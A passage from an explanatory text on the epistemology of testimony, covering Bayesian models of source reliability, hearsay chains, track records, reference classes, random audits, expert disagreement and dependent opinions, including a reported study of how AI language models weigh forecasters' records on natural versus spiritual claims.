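The hearers in these simulations also took a shortcut. After each report they kept one probability for the claim and one for the source's reliability, but forgot how the two were connected. In the table above, a reliable source says "yes" only when the claim is true. Suppose the same source says "yes" again, and an unreliable source would again have answered at random. A hearer who remembers the connection should now put the probability that the source is reliable at 0.29, while one who keeps only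 the two separate probabilities will put it at 0.09. Merdes and colleagues note that the shortcut can also make the final belief depend on the order in which reports arrive. But they doubt that real people could avoid it, since they would have to remember every report and recalculate from all of them each time.

### Judging a source by one's own beliefs

In both models the hearer judges the source by whether it agrees with her. Merdes and colleagues begin with Anna, who thinks vaccines do not cause autism and reads a post by a distant acquaintance claiming that they do. It seems reasonable for her to think less of the acquaintance. Participants in experiments by Collins and colleagues read, for instance, that one of the best remedies for a bad cough was plenty to drink, or that it was Valium. They likewise trusted a source less after an unexpected claim, and they gave less weight to claims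 from sources they did not trust.

But Anna's neighbour, who already believes that vaccines cause autism, can reason in the same way. Say that Anna gives the claim a probability of 0.1 and her neighbour 0.9, and that both trust the acquaintance at 0.5. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing the acquaintance make the claim lowers Anna's trust to 0.17 and raises her neighbour's to 0.64. The acquaintance then says that the local reservoir is polluted, which both of them had thought as likely as not. Anna should now give this a probability of 0.58 and her neighbour 0.82, a difference due entirely to their earlier disagreement about vaccines.

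Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If Anna has good evidence about vaccines, the post is a sign that the acquaintance is careless, and it would be silly to ignore it. Her neighbour's reasoning is bad because it starts from a poorly supported belief. But each will feel that the post has confirmed their judgement, though neither has learned anything new about how often the acquaintance is right. Collins and colleagues report that in simulated societies that follow Olsson's model, groups typically drift towards opposite extremes, and this can happen quickly once each side treats the other's word as evidence that the opposite is true.

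Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of an unknown source. A hearer does better if she can compare some of the source's past claims with what happened, as doctors do when they find out which positive pregnancy tests were followed by a baby. Anna and her neighbour could both look up the water company's measurements, and the result would not depend on their views on vaccines.

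### Chains of hearsay

Often the person who tells you something heard it from someone else. Suppose the nurse who was with your brother when he died told your aunt that he had forgiven you, your aunt told your cousin, and your cousin told you. Assume each of the three gets the message backwards one time in ten.

The nurse's version is right 90% of the time. Your aunt's is right if she and the nurse were both accurate, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or if both reversed the message, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That makes 82%. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures for longer chains:

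| People in the chain | Message is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 82% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 76% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 66% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.2 |

After ten people, the message is barely more reliable than a coin toss. One careless person is enough to limit the reliability of a short chain. Even if the nurse and your aunt never made mistakes, your cousin's one-in-ten error rate would limit the likelihood ratio to 9.

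In 1699 the mathematician John Craig used a calculation of this kind to work out when the evidence for the Gospels would run out, and he expected Christ to return before then. Laplace, who thought the analysis faulty, gives the date as 1,454 years after Craig wrote. According to Earman, Hume had replied that the later links in this chain were only printers and copyists. That is a good answer to the worry about copying, because if each person in a chain of ten reverses the message once in 1,000 times, the final version is still right 99% of the time. But accurate copying cannot correct a mistake by the first witness.

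People who pass on stories also tend to make errors in one direction. If one person in ten turns a dull story into an exciting one and nobody does the reverse, a dull story will have become exciting 65% of the time after ten people have passed it on. Hearing an exciting story from the tenth person therefore favors an exciting original by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, whereas hearing a dull one means the original must have been dull.

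A detail that nobody would hit on by accident survives retelling much better than a simple yes or no. Laplace's analysis covers this case too. If the message is one number out of a million and each person garbles it one time in ten, it reaches the tenth listener intact about 35% of the time. Two errors hardly ever cancel out, but they also hardly ever produce the same wrong number, so hearing a particular number still raises its probability from one in a million to about 35%.

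Suppose your cousin adds that your brother mentioned the *Sandpiper*, a boat you and he built as children. The nurse, your aunt and your cousin had never heard of it before. If he said the name, it had about a 73% chance of getting through all three people intact. If he didn't, the chance of it turning up by mistake might be one in a million, which makes the likelihood ratio about 730,000. You can be confident that he talked about the boat, but any of the three could still have changed "I can't forgive" to "I forgive".

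## Track records and how far they reach

A hearer can judge a source by comparing his past claims with what happened, rather than by whether he agrees with her. Suppose a neighbour has forecast on 20 Saturdays whether it would rain the next day, and has been right 18 times. She should put the chance that his next forecast is right slightly below 90%, because he may have been lucky over so few forecasts. Likewise, nobody would expect him to be right every time after a single correct forecast.

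Laplace found a rule for such cases. It assumes that, before seeing any results, the hearer treats every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability that the next claim is right is then

(claims that were right + 1) / (all claims + 2).

For the neighbour this is 19/22, or about 0.86. With no record it is 1/2, and after one correct forecast it is 2/3.

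A picture like one that Bayes used explains the extra numbers. A marker lands at random on a line, and then a point lands at random for each forecast. A forecast is right if its point is to the left of the marker, so the further right the marker is, the more reliable the neighbour. Eighteen points have landed to the left of the marker and two to the right. The marker and the 20 points divide the line into 22 gaps, 19 of them to the left of the marker, and if you know only the order of the marker and points, the next point is equally likely to land in any gap.

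On the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that his true reliability is between about 0.70 and 0.97. If the hearer thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and he predicts it, she should become 86% sure it will rain. If he had been right only 10 times in 20, the rule would give 11/22, or 50%, and his forecast should not change her estimate.

Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least 18 out of 20 forecasts right only about once in 5,000 sets of 20. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for such a record if it belongs to a neighbour whose forecasts you have followed from the start, but a good one if it belongs to a tipster you heard of because he did best out of 5,000. In a place where it rains one day in ten, the neighbour could also get 18 right by forecasting "dry" every time.

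### Records without a mistake

Suppose you check 60 randomly chosen dates in a long local history against parish registers, and all of them are right. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule for surgeons with a similar problem, where an operation has not yet gone wrong in a particular way. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. For the 60 dates, the upper limit for the error rate is about 5%.

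If 5% of the dates in the book were wrong, the chance that 60 picked at random would all be right is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely. To have similar confidence that the error rate is below 1%, you would have to check 300 dates without finding a mistake.

The 5% figure is an upper limit, and the best guess is lower. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next date is wrong at 1/62, or 1.6%, and another standard way of representing ignorance gives half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such conflicts and add that using the upper limit out of caution can lead to a worse choice. For example, a reader who took the error rate to be 5% would choose a rival history with a known error rate of 3%, although the first book is probably better. She would do better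 to start from what she knows about how often local histories get dates wrong.

### How well people learn from records

People can learn from a record without doing any of this arithmetic. In the experiments reported in *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined a planet where either a blue or a green policy was better in each round. They saw how many of a news station's five experts backed each colour, said how confident they were, and then learned the answer. The experts at one station were right 75% of the time, at another 50%, and at a third 25%. After 28 rounds with each station, the 123 participants on average followed the first, gave little weight to the second, and treated the third's views as a reason to believe the opposite.

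They had more trouble with a biased station. Its experts backed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but also half the time when green was better. If only three of its five experts back blue, the evidence therefore favours green by more than four to one. Many participants never noticed the bias. In a second experiment, 111 people did not learn the answer and saw only the opinions of five other, fallible experts. They believed the misleading station at first, and on average they did not adjust for the biased one at all.

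A single success rate hides this kind of bias. If each policy is better half the time, one of the biased experts is right in 70% of rounds overall, but he is right 83% of the time when he says "green" and only 64% of the time when he says "blue". A hearer should therefore keep separate scores for good and bad reviews, or for predictions of booms and slumps.

### Claims that become checkable

To score an expert's track record, you need to know the right answers, but people usually consult experts because they don't know them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only have guessed whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up.

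Goldman says that if an astronomer repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. Few people alive now will live to check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but they can use the record of earlier predictions. Millions of Americans watched the eclipse of April 2024 arrive when astronomers had said it would.

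Repairs work the same way. You may have no idea why your car won't start, but you can tell whether it starts after the mechanic replaces the part she blamed. Goldman points out that such questions often have a huge number of possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Picking the faulty part out of 1,000 by chance is about as improbable as calling ten coin tosses in a row. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, but her record is harder to read because many patients get better anyway, so the test is whether hers recover faster than people who took nothing.

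Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence a novice can have, but he admits that novices can seldom get them. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. This is one reason Goldman also considers other signs of expertise.

### When everyone follows the best record

In *Track Records*, Huang found with a computer simulation that even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing from six possible answers. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her opinion, and some make larger errors than others. Everyone can see everyone's record, and the scientists also take account of the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted best so far.

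In 600 runs of 100 rounds each, scientists who listened to the best predictors ended up less accurate on average than scientists who worked alone. The scientists whom most others consulted were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

Huang's explanation is that early track records are mostly luck. A few lucky scientists attract followers, and their mistakes spread until everyone holds similar opinions, so later results hardly distinguish one scientist from another. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who thinks the figure is 72% predicts almost as well as someone who has it right, and it would take thousands of tosses to tell the two apart.

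The most effective remedy was to have the scientists ignore each other's opinions for the first 50 rounds, which greatly improved their accuracy once they began to listen. Making half of them choose their informants at random helped a little. Neither remedy is easy to apply outside a simulation, since some decisions cannot wait and no scientist wants to be the one who consults people with bad records. Huang also mentions a similar model, by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult, with much better results.

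The simulation is a warning mainly for people who influence the sources they score. Writing down your neighbour's forecasts does not make them worse. Even so, someone who finds that ten economists have excellent records should ask whether the economists made their forecasts independently, and should give little weight to an excellent first year.

### Which past cases count

Huang notes that a top scientist may have a poor record because she takes on only very hard problems. Her success rate is accurate, but it would be a bad guide to how she would do on easy problems. A hearer estimates reliability from a reference class, the set of past cases the hearer treats as similar enough to the present one. The same report can count for or against a claim depending on which class the hearer chooses, and philosophers call the difficulty of making this choice the reference class problem.

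Suppose Sarah is 80% sure that her colleague Mark is good at his job. Another colleague, Anna, then tells her that his work is sloppy. In Sarah's experience, Anna is right about 80% of the time. The probability that Anna would make this complaint is therefore 80% if Mark is bad at his job and 20% if he is good and she is mistaken. Her complaint cuts the odds that he is good by a factor of four, from 4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so Sarah should now be 50% sure that he is good.

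But Anna has recently lost an award to Mark. Suppose Sarah thinks that people who criticise someone who has just beaten them are right only 30% of the time. The same complaint now has a probability of 0.7 if Mark is good and 0.3 if he is bad. This raises the odds that he is good to more than 9 to 1, so Sarah should be about 90% sure that he is.

One view is that both answers are reasonable, because Sarah can't tell from what she knows whether honesty or jealousy is the better guide to what Anna says about Mark. One objection is that she should then suspend judgement. Defenders reply that this would be right if neither reading of the evidence gave a definite answer, but here both do. When two respected statistical models disagree, as often happens, scientists usually adopt one for the time being or combine them. If they had to suspend judgement every time, much of science would stop.

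Another objection is that Sarah should average the two classes. With equal weights, Anna's reliability comes to 0.55 and Sarah's confidence in Mark falls only slightly, to 77%. Defenders reply that she has no better grounds for equal weights than for any others, so she faces the same problem in choosing the weights. Some object that her choice is then arbitrary, and defenders answer that practical considerations can settle it, such as the value of her friendship with Mark or the harm to his team if she is wrong about him, though a bribe would not be a proper reason.

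Sarah has no formula for choosing the class, but the problem is smaller than the gap between 50% and 90% suggests. Anna's complaint can make Sarah more confident in Mark only if Anna complains more readily about good colleagues than about bad ones. A jealous rival would more likely complain about both equally, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, so Sarah should stay at 80%. The harm to Mark's team is a good reason to look into his work, but it doesn't make the complaint more likely to be true.

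Sarah could also look for cases that resemble this one more closely, such as what Anna has said about other people who beat her, but there will be few of them. If Sarah remembers two such remarks and one was fair, Laplace's rule gives 2/4, with a very wide range around it. A broader class would give her more cases, but they may not be relevant. She would probably learn more by reading one of Mark's reports.

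### From claims you can check to claims you cannot

Choosing a reference class is hardest when nobody can ever check claims of the kind in question. Suppose a nurse tells you your brother's last words, which you cannot verify. You compare 60 random entries in her ward notes with the hospital's machines, and every time and dose is right. How much should that increase your trust in her account of his words?

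A record on checked claims supports an unchecked one if the source needs the same competence for both, has the same incentives to be truthful about both, and cannot tell which claims anyone will check. The nurse's record meets none of these conditions fully. Copying a number from a screen is easier than making out a dying man's mumbling. She has no reason to misreport a dose out of kindness, but she might misreport the man's words to comfort his brother. She also knows that hospitals inspect ward notes and that nobody can check her account of a private conversation.

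Her record is still some evidence, because a careless person would probably have made mistakes in the notes too. But you would learn more from a few deaths where a relative also heard the patient. Those cases test her hearing and her willingness to repeat painful words, though not what she does when she knows nobody else was listening.

### Building trust in order to spend it

Sources can also be accurate so that people will believe them later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown. The only way to seem reliable is to behave reliably, so a source benefits from giving accurate and valuable information for a while. Sobel's theory explains how people can work together for years without a binding contract, and when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), sources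 in later models also typically build trust first and then destroy it by exploiting it.

A long record of accurate answers may not help the hearer, because it is evidence only against liars who might already have lied. Suppose you think a financial adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be a swindler who tells the truth about small sums and will lie when you bring him your life savings. After a hundred accurate answers about small sums, the probability that he is honest is still one half, since the swindler would have given the same answers. If the swindler instead lied half the time about small sums, three accurate answers would make the odds 8 to 1 that the adviser was honest.

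You may learn more about whether to trust someone from what he stands to gain by deceiving you than from another hundred of his answers on small matters. If your trust earns him £2,000 a year, he has little reason to cheat you of £500, but £200,000 might tempt him, and so might £500 in the week before he retires abroad.

A false record can also make a source look uninformed. Bils and colleagues study a spy whose target knows the spy is an enemy but not whether he has secret intelligence. The spy leaves the intelligence unused for a while so that the target thinks he has none and acts more openly.

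The adviser loses his reputation when the money disappears, but a source who lies only about what nobody can check can keep his for life. As long as he is honest about everything else, his record will look exactly like that of a source who never lies.

### Random audits

Hearers can deal with part of this problem by choosing at random which claims to check. Suppose an employer draws lots to check one in ten expense claims after employees have submitted them. An employee who submits 20 false claims has a 12% chance of escaping detection, and one who submits 50 has a chance of about half a per cent. The employer should draw the lots afterwards for the same reason that the stranger in Freivalds's test must commit to his grid before you toss the coins.

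A clean audit also supports the claims that nobody checked. If 60 randomly chosen claims are all genuine, the 5% limit applies to all the claims, because the employees could not have known which would be checked. An audit is much worse at catching one large false claim. A single false claim for £10,000 still has a 90% chance of getting through, so the employer should check large claims more often than small ones, or check every large one.

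Random checks cannot cover claims that nobody is able to check. The nearest substitute is to ask a question that the source believes is uncheckable but whose answer the hearer knows. In 1909 the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall asked the medium Leonora Piper for messages from a dead niece he had invented, Bessie Beals, and Piper gave him some. Failing such a test is serious evidence against a medium's other messages, although passing it would show only that she did not make up that particular one.

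### River forecasts and spirits

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far AI language models apply a speaker's record on checkable claims to claims that cannot be checked. The models read about Harrow, an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, make a yes-or-no prediction about the river each week. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then read claims made by one man or the other and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be true.

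Each of eight pairs of claims gave one natural and one spiritual explanation for the same event. For example, a man might say that the village's summer fever started in the goat pens, or that the spirits of the burial ground had sent it. Guan never gave the true cause. The table shows how many points higher the average rating was when the better forecaster made the claim. The last two columns come from a version in which the model was told in its prompt that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew spirits were real.

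| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as villager | Spiritual causes, as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
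| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

For comparison, Laplace's rule gives the two men reliabilities of 86% and 50%, so a forecast that had seemed as likely as not should be rated 36 percentage points more likely if it comes from the more reliable man. All six models used the men's track records to judge new forecasts, and five also used them to judge claims about natural causes. Hardly any of the more reliable man's advantage carried over to claims about spiritual causes.

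The result is only partly explained, at most, by the spiritual claims starting too low to move. The models' average ratings for these claims ranged from 0 to 7 when neither man endorsed them. Under Bayes' rule, a claim that starts at 5% should rise to about 25% if someone who is right 86% of the time on such matters makes it, but stay at 5% if the speaker is right half the time. That would put a gap of about 20 points between the two men. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the unendorsed spiritual claims at about 5 on average, but its gap was practically zero.

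The villager version tests this explanation more directly, because its unendorsed spiritual claims started between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in all but one of the five models that had shown it. The exception was Qwen, so a low starting point may explain its result, but not the others. The evidence is fairly weak, since there were only eight events and five of the models answered each villager prompt only once. The models may also have been playing the part of a villager instead of reasoning about a world with spirits.

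Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, his advantage on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points, and he gained almost nothing on spiritual ones. In three models, crediting intuition reduced his advantage less than crediting a spirit did. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen, it reduced his advantage about as much or more, perhaps because nobody can check either method.

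Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different result in the villager version. On spiritual causes, it gave the better forecaster an advantage of 3.0 points when he used the post and 14.4 points when he credited the river spirit. This difference makes sense because 18 correct weeks using the post are evidence only that he can read it, but if spirits exist and one really supplies his forecasts, the same record is evidence that he is in touch with it.

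By the same reasoning, the models' treatment of natural causes seems more questionable than their treatment of spirits. Skill at predicting a river does not make a man an expert on fever, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on natural causes as on the river. Llama-3.3-70B gave him almost no extra credit on natural causes, which may have been more reasonable.

Guan did not run the village experiment on people, although earlier studies have found that children limit how far they trust a speaker who has been accurate. Two other experiments allowed a comparison between people and models. People in 24 countries had found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, but most of the models' ratings favored the spiritual leader. When a trusted expert called the workings of a religious belief "a mystery", people's confidence in the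 belief fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while models answering as the same people hardly changed their ratings. The models seem to separate spiritual from natural claims more sharply than people do.

### Reports of inner states

A dentist can count how often a patient has been right about which tooth needed treatment, but not how often she was in pain when she said she was. People can check a report of pain against the pain itself only in their own case. Each of us knows that we usually say "that hurts" when something hurts. We assume that other people do too, because they have similar bodies and learned the words in similar circumstances, such as falling over.

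Some reports about a speaker's own mind are easier to test than others. If someone says she is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Researchers test AI systems the same way, by comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right. This method can't test a chatbot's statement "I find this problem interesting", because there are no right answers to count.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people treat a chatbot's statements inconsistently. They question and rely on its statements about history much as they would a person's, but dismiss its statements about feelings without considering them. They often say that training merely taught the system to talk that way, but training also produced its statements about the Battle of Hastings. People who dismiss a chatbot's claim to have feelings may also accept its denial at face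 value, although training shapes both.

We can check a system's claims about the Battle of Hastings by looking them up. The texts it learned from contain the results of historical research, whereas what they say about feelings describes human ones and gives the system no evidence about its own. Petruzella concedes that this difference is real but doubts that it settles the matter. We accept people's reports of pain without an outside check, and to reply that people have direct access to their feelings and machines don't is to assume the point in dispute.

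According to Petruzella, the best version of the objection is that we trust other people because they are built like us. Petruzella replies that biology alone cannot be what matters, because we are much less sure that insects are conscious than that mammals are. If the relevant features are things like complexity or how a system works, a machine might have them too. Denials of experience are not safe evidence either, since patients with depersonalisation disorder sincerely say that they feel like automatons while plainly continuing to have experiences.

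Petruzella is right that affirmations and denials deserve the same suspicion. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because a hearer who relies on track records ought to treat a system's answers about history differently from its reports on inner states. A thousand correct answers about history are evidence that the system can reproduce what historians know, but reporting on an inner state would take a different ability. Doubting those reports is not a prejudice against machines, since the same reasoning justifies doubting a medium who is reliable about train times.

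Petruzella proposes that researchers say in advance what would change their minds and compare a system's self-reports with its behaviour and with what goes on inside it. Such work could show that the words "I am uncertain" correlate with a particular internal state and are not just a phrase the system has picked up. It would be harder to show that the system feels anything in that state.

Petruzella applies this proposal to a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 described "something that feels like *caring*" about the discussion and then listed three possible causes, including imitation of human writing. Petruzella thinks that simple training explanations do not obviously predict such specific doubts. The doubts seem to be weak evidence, since a system could learn them from the many careful doubts people have written about their own minds. If developers train one chatbot to claim feelings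 and another to deny them, and each would give its trained answer whether or not it had feelings, asking them should not make a hearer any surer.

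## Choosing between experts and counting heads

Suppose Ruth, an engineer, tells you the crack in your wall means the house is sinking and needs new foundations. Omar, also an engineer, says the clay under the house is only swelling and shrinking with the seasons, and that you should fill the crack and do nothing more. You know nothing about soil and have no record of how often either has been right. A default right to believe what people tell you does not help, because it would let you believe each of them, and they cannot both be right.

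Goldman calls a layperson's problem of choosing between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. Plato raised something like it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. John Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in an expert is blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she may still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

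Most of what experts say is esoteric, Goldman's term for claims the novice cannot check. If Ruth cites the strength of the clay, you can't tell whether her figure is right or what follows from it. But if Omar says that the crack closes every winter, you can look at old photographs. Goldman also suggests watching how the dispute goes. If Omar answers each of Ruth's points and she never answers any of his, you may infer that he probably knows more, even though you can't judge his answers. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because a well-coached witness has both. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives the whole performance almost no weight, since a quack may do as well as a real expert. He is surely right about polish, but an objection that someone keeps dodging seems better evidence, if you know enough to recognise an answer.

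Credentials show that other experts once found someone competent. Lacking them would count against a builder who merely called himself an engineer, but Ruth and Omar both have degrees. People can also keep their credentials after their judgement declines. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he began to dispute that a virus causes AIDS.

You can also ask whether Ruth's firm would get the contract for the foundations. Track records are often hard to get, but here you might be able to put one together by asking both engineers for the addresses of houses they inspected ten years ago and going to see whether the walls have moved.

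### Whether using the signs takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are good signs and that people already use them. But he argues that they cannot settle a real dispute for a novice, because she lacks the expertise to use them well.

Levy's best example is agreement among experts. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but say the scientists are following the herd. To judge that, you would have to know how much the scientists should rely on each other. Some reliance is healthy, as when a biologist with no special knowledge of evolution accepts the theory from her colleagues. The right amount varies between fields, and Levy thinks only people who know a field can judge what that amount is.

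The other signs have similar problems. Industries can hire skilled debaters. Dissenters can set up their own institutions and prizes, and can find allies with excellent credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Even past success may be in dispute, since researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates.

Philosophers call an expert who judges questions outside their own field an epistemic trespasser, and treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy sees no reason to expect a novice to do better. In his view, the signs of expertise only extend trust that a person already has. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the people they employ, while someone who trusts a rival institute will trust its staff, though both may have checked credentials conscientiously.

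That is hard to answer when someone starts by trusting the wrong people. She is in the same position as Anna's neighbour, who applied Bayes' rule correctly to a bad starting belief about vaccines. But some evidence about an expert, such as an eclipse that arrives on time or a car that starts, doesn't depend on which institutions you already trust. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves this way train and rate others, so a novice can extend her confidence from the cases she has checked to other experts.

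Levy would say that such evidence seldom settles a dispute, because any dispute it could settle would already be over. That fairly describes public controversies that have lasted for decades, but it fits your wall much less well, since nobody has organised a campaign to confuse you about it. Evidence can also be useful without being decisive. If it makes Omar twice as likely as Ruth to be right, you should lean towards Omar, though it would be wise to get another opinion before risking the house.

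Grundmann is more hopeful than Levy. He thinks laypeople can begin by trusting the members of a science, because they know roughly how a science selects and tests its members. They can then side with whatever view most of those scientists share. They should withdraw their trust if they learn that the science has stopped working properly, as Soviet genetics did under Trofim Lysenko. Levy wants to improve the signs that help people recognise reliable sources. He compares this to the trade associations that grew up when buyers no longer knew sellers personally. On either proposal, a novice will often rely on agreement, so she needs to know how much evidence agreement provides.

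### When another opinion adds weight

If four more engineers agree with Ruth, their agreement may not be further evidence that she is right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as he is, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

Goldman works out the likelihood ratio for a guru and a follower who make the same claim. It is the ratio for the guru's report multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that the follower agrees if the guru is right divided by the probability that he agrees if the guru is wrong. A follower who would repeat anything the guru says is certain to agree in both cases, so the second ratio is 1. It is also 1 for a follower who repeats 40% of what the guru says, as long as he chooses what to repeat without regard to whether it is true.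 Goldman concludes that if you know two people's opinions are completely dependent in this way, only one of them should affect your own.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses a logic exam to show how much an independent opinion can add. Beth and Chad each answer correctly five times in six. You haven't seen the problem and think "yes" and "no" equally likely, so if Beth writes "yes", you should be 83% sure she is right, which is odds of 5 to 1. If Chad worked separately and also wrote "yes", the odds rise to 25 to 1, or about 96%. If he copied her, they stay at 5 to 1.

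Most real cases are in between. Suppose Chad copies Beth on some questions, chosen at random, and works out the rest for himself. If he copies half the time, he will agree with her 11 times in 12 when she is right and 7 times in 12 when she is wrong. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 11/7, or about 1.6. The same calculation gives these figures:

| How often Chad copies Beth | Likelihood ratio of his agreement | Probability that their answer is right |
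|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 96% |
| One time in ten | 3.4 | 94% |
| One time in four | 2.3 | 92% |
| Half the time | 1.6 | 89% |
| Always | 1 | 83% |

Even a little copying from Beth makes Chad's agreement much less valuable, because his agreement is useful mainly for ruling out her mistakes, and when he copies her he repeats them.

Opinions can also be dependent when nobody copies. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Dawn watches its head instead, which is equally reliable. If nobody misapplies either method, and Dawn says a chicken is female while the millions say it is male, each answer is equally likely to be right. The millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

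A minority can outweigh a majority whose members are not independent. Suppose ten experts repeat what one leader says, while three others work independently and reach the opposite conclusion. If the leader and the three are each right five times in six, the odds are 125 to 5, or 25 to 1, in favour of the three.

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that dependence can even make a group less reliable than its members. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if exactly two of them are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority will be right only 55% of the time.

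It helps to find experts who make different mistakes. If Beth and Chad never made the same mistake, any answer they shared would have to be right. You usually can't be sure of that, but people who are good at different things are less likely to share mistakes than people who trained together. You might learn more about your wall from one soil scientist than from three more engineers from Ruth's old department.

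### Followers who choose well

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*) rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2007). Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so if sensible neighbours who know a forecaster's track record repeat whatever she says about the weather, their trust is evidence that she is worth listening to.

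Someone's choice of which expert to follow can be evidence about that expert, even if he has no expertise himself. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the rest do no better than a coin toss. A forecaster you know nothing about then has a 70% chance of being right. Your neighbour cannot forecast, but say he has an 80% chance of following a good forecaster and a 20% chance of following a bad one. If you learn that he follows a particular forecaster, the chance that she is good rises from 50% to 80%, and you should expect her to be right 82% of the time.

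Barnett, answering a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey, replies that the added weight comes from the follower's judgement that the expert is reliable, not from the follower's agreement. If you already know that Chad has checked Beth's general reliability and approves of her, you should trust her answer more even if he is ill and misses the exam. Once you have counted his approval, seeing him copy her answer gives you no further evidence. This seems to save most of Goldman's principle, because followers can give you evidence about the person they follow but not fresh evidence about each thing she says.

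The number of people who follow an expert matters only if they chose separately. If one neighbour follows a forecaster just because another does, his choice adds no evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Economists call a long chain of such choices an information cascade, and Coady thinks research on cascades shows what is right about Goldman's principle.

Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would know better than outsiders which colleagues to believe. Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's claim that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because hearers drop the implausible ones. Hearers who share a prejudice will find a false story plausible if it fits that prejudice, which is how accusations of ritual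 murder against Jews spread in medieval Europe. But researchers have found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time, probably because the staff care about the answer and some of them are in a position to know it.

### Agreement on something unlikely

In their chapter on testimony, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found that when several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report may deserve more confidence than a more plausible one, even though an improbable claim is normally harder to believe.

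Their basic model, in which a source is either fully reliable or answers at random, shows how this happens. Suppose one passenger on a train is a thief, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Each witness has an even chance of being reliable, in which case he names the thief. Otherwise he names a passenger at random.

| Passengers | Probability that the named passenger is guilty, after one witness | After two independent witnesses name the same passenger |
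|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% |

The more passengers there are, the less sure you should be that a single witness has named the right one. But if two witnesses name the same passenger, you should be surer when there are a hundred passengers than when there are two. Two witnesses who are both guessing will agree half the time if there are two passengers, but only one time in a hundred if there are a hundred. Chance is a poor explanation for agreement in the second case, so at least one of the witnesses probably knows.

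Agreement between witnesses can make an improbable claim more credible than a probable one only if there are many possible wrong answers, so that two people are unlikely to give the same one by accident. If the witnesses can only say "yes" or "no", and guess "yes" half the time, an improbable claim is always less credible than a probable one with the same support.

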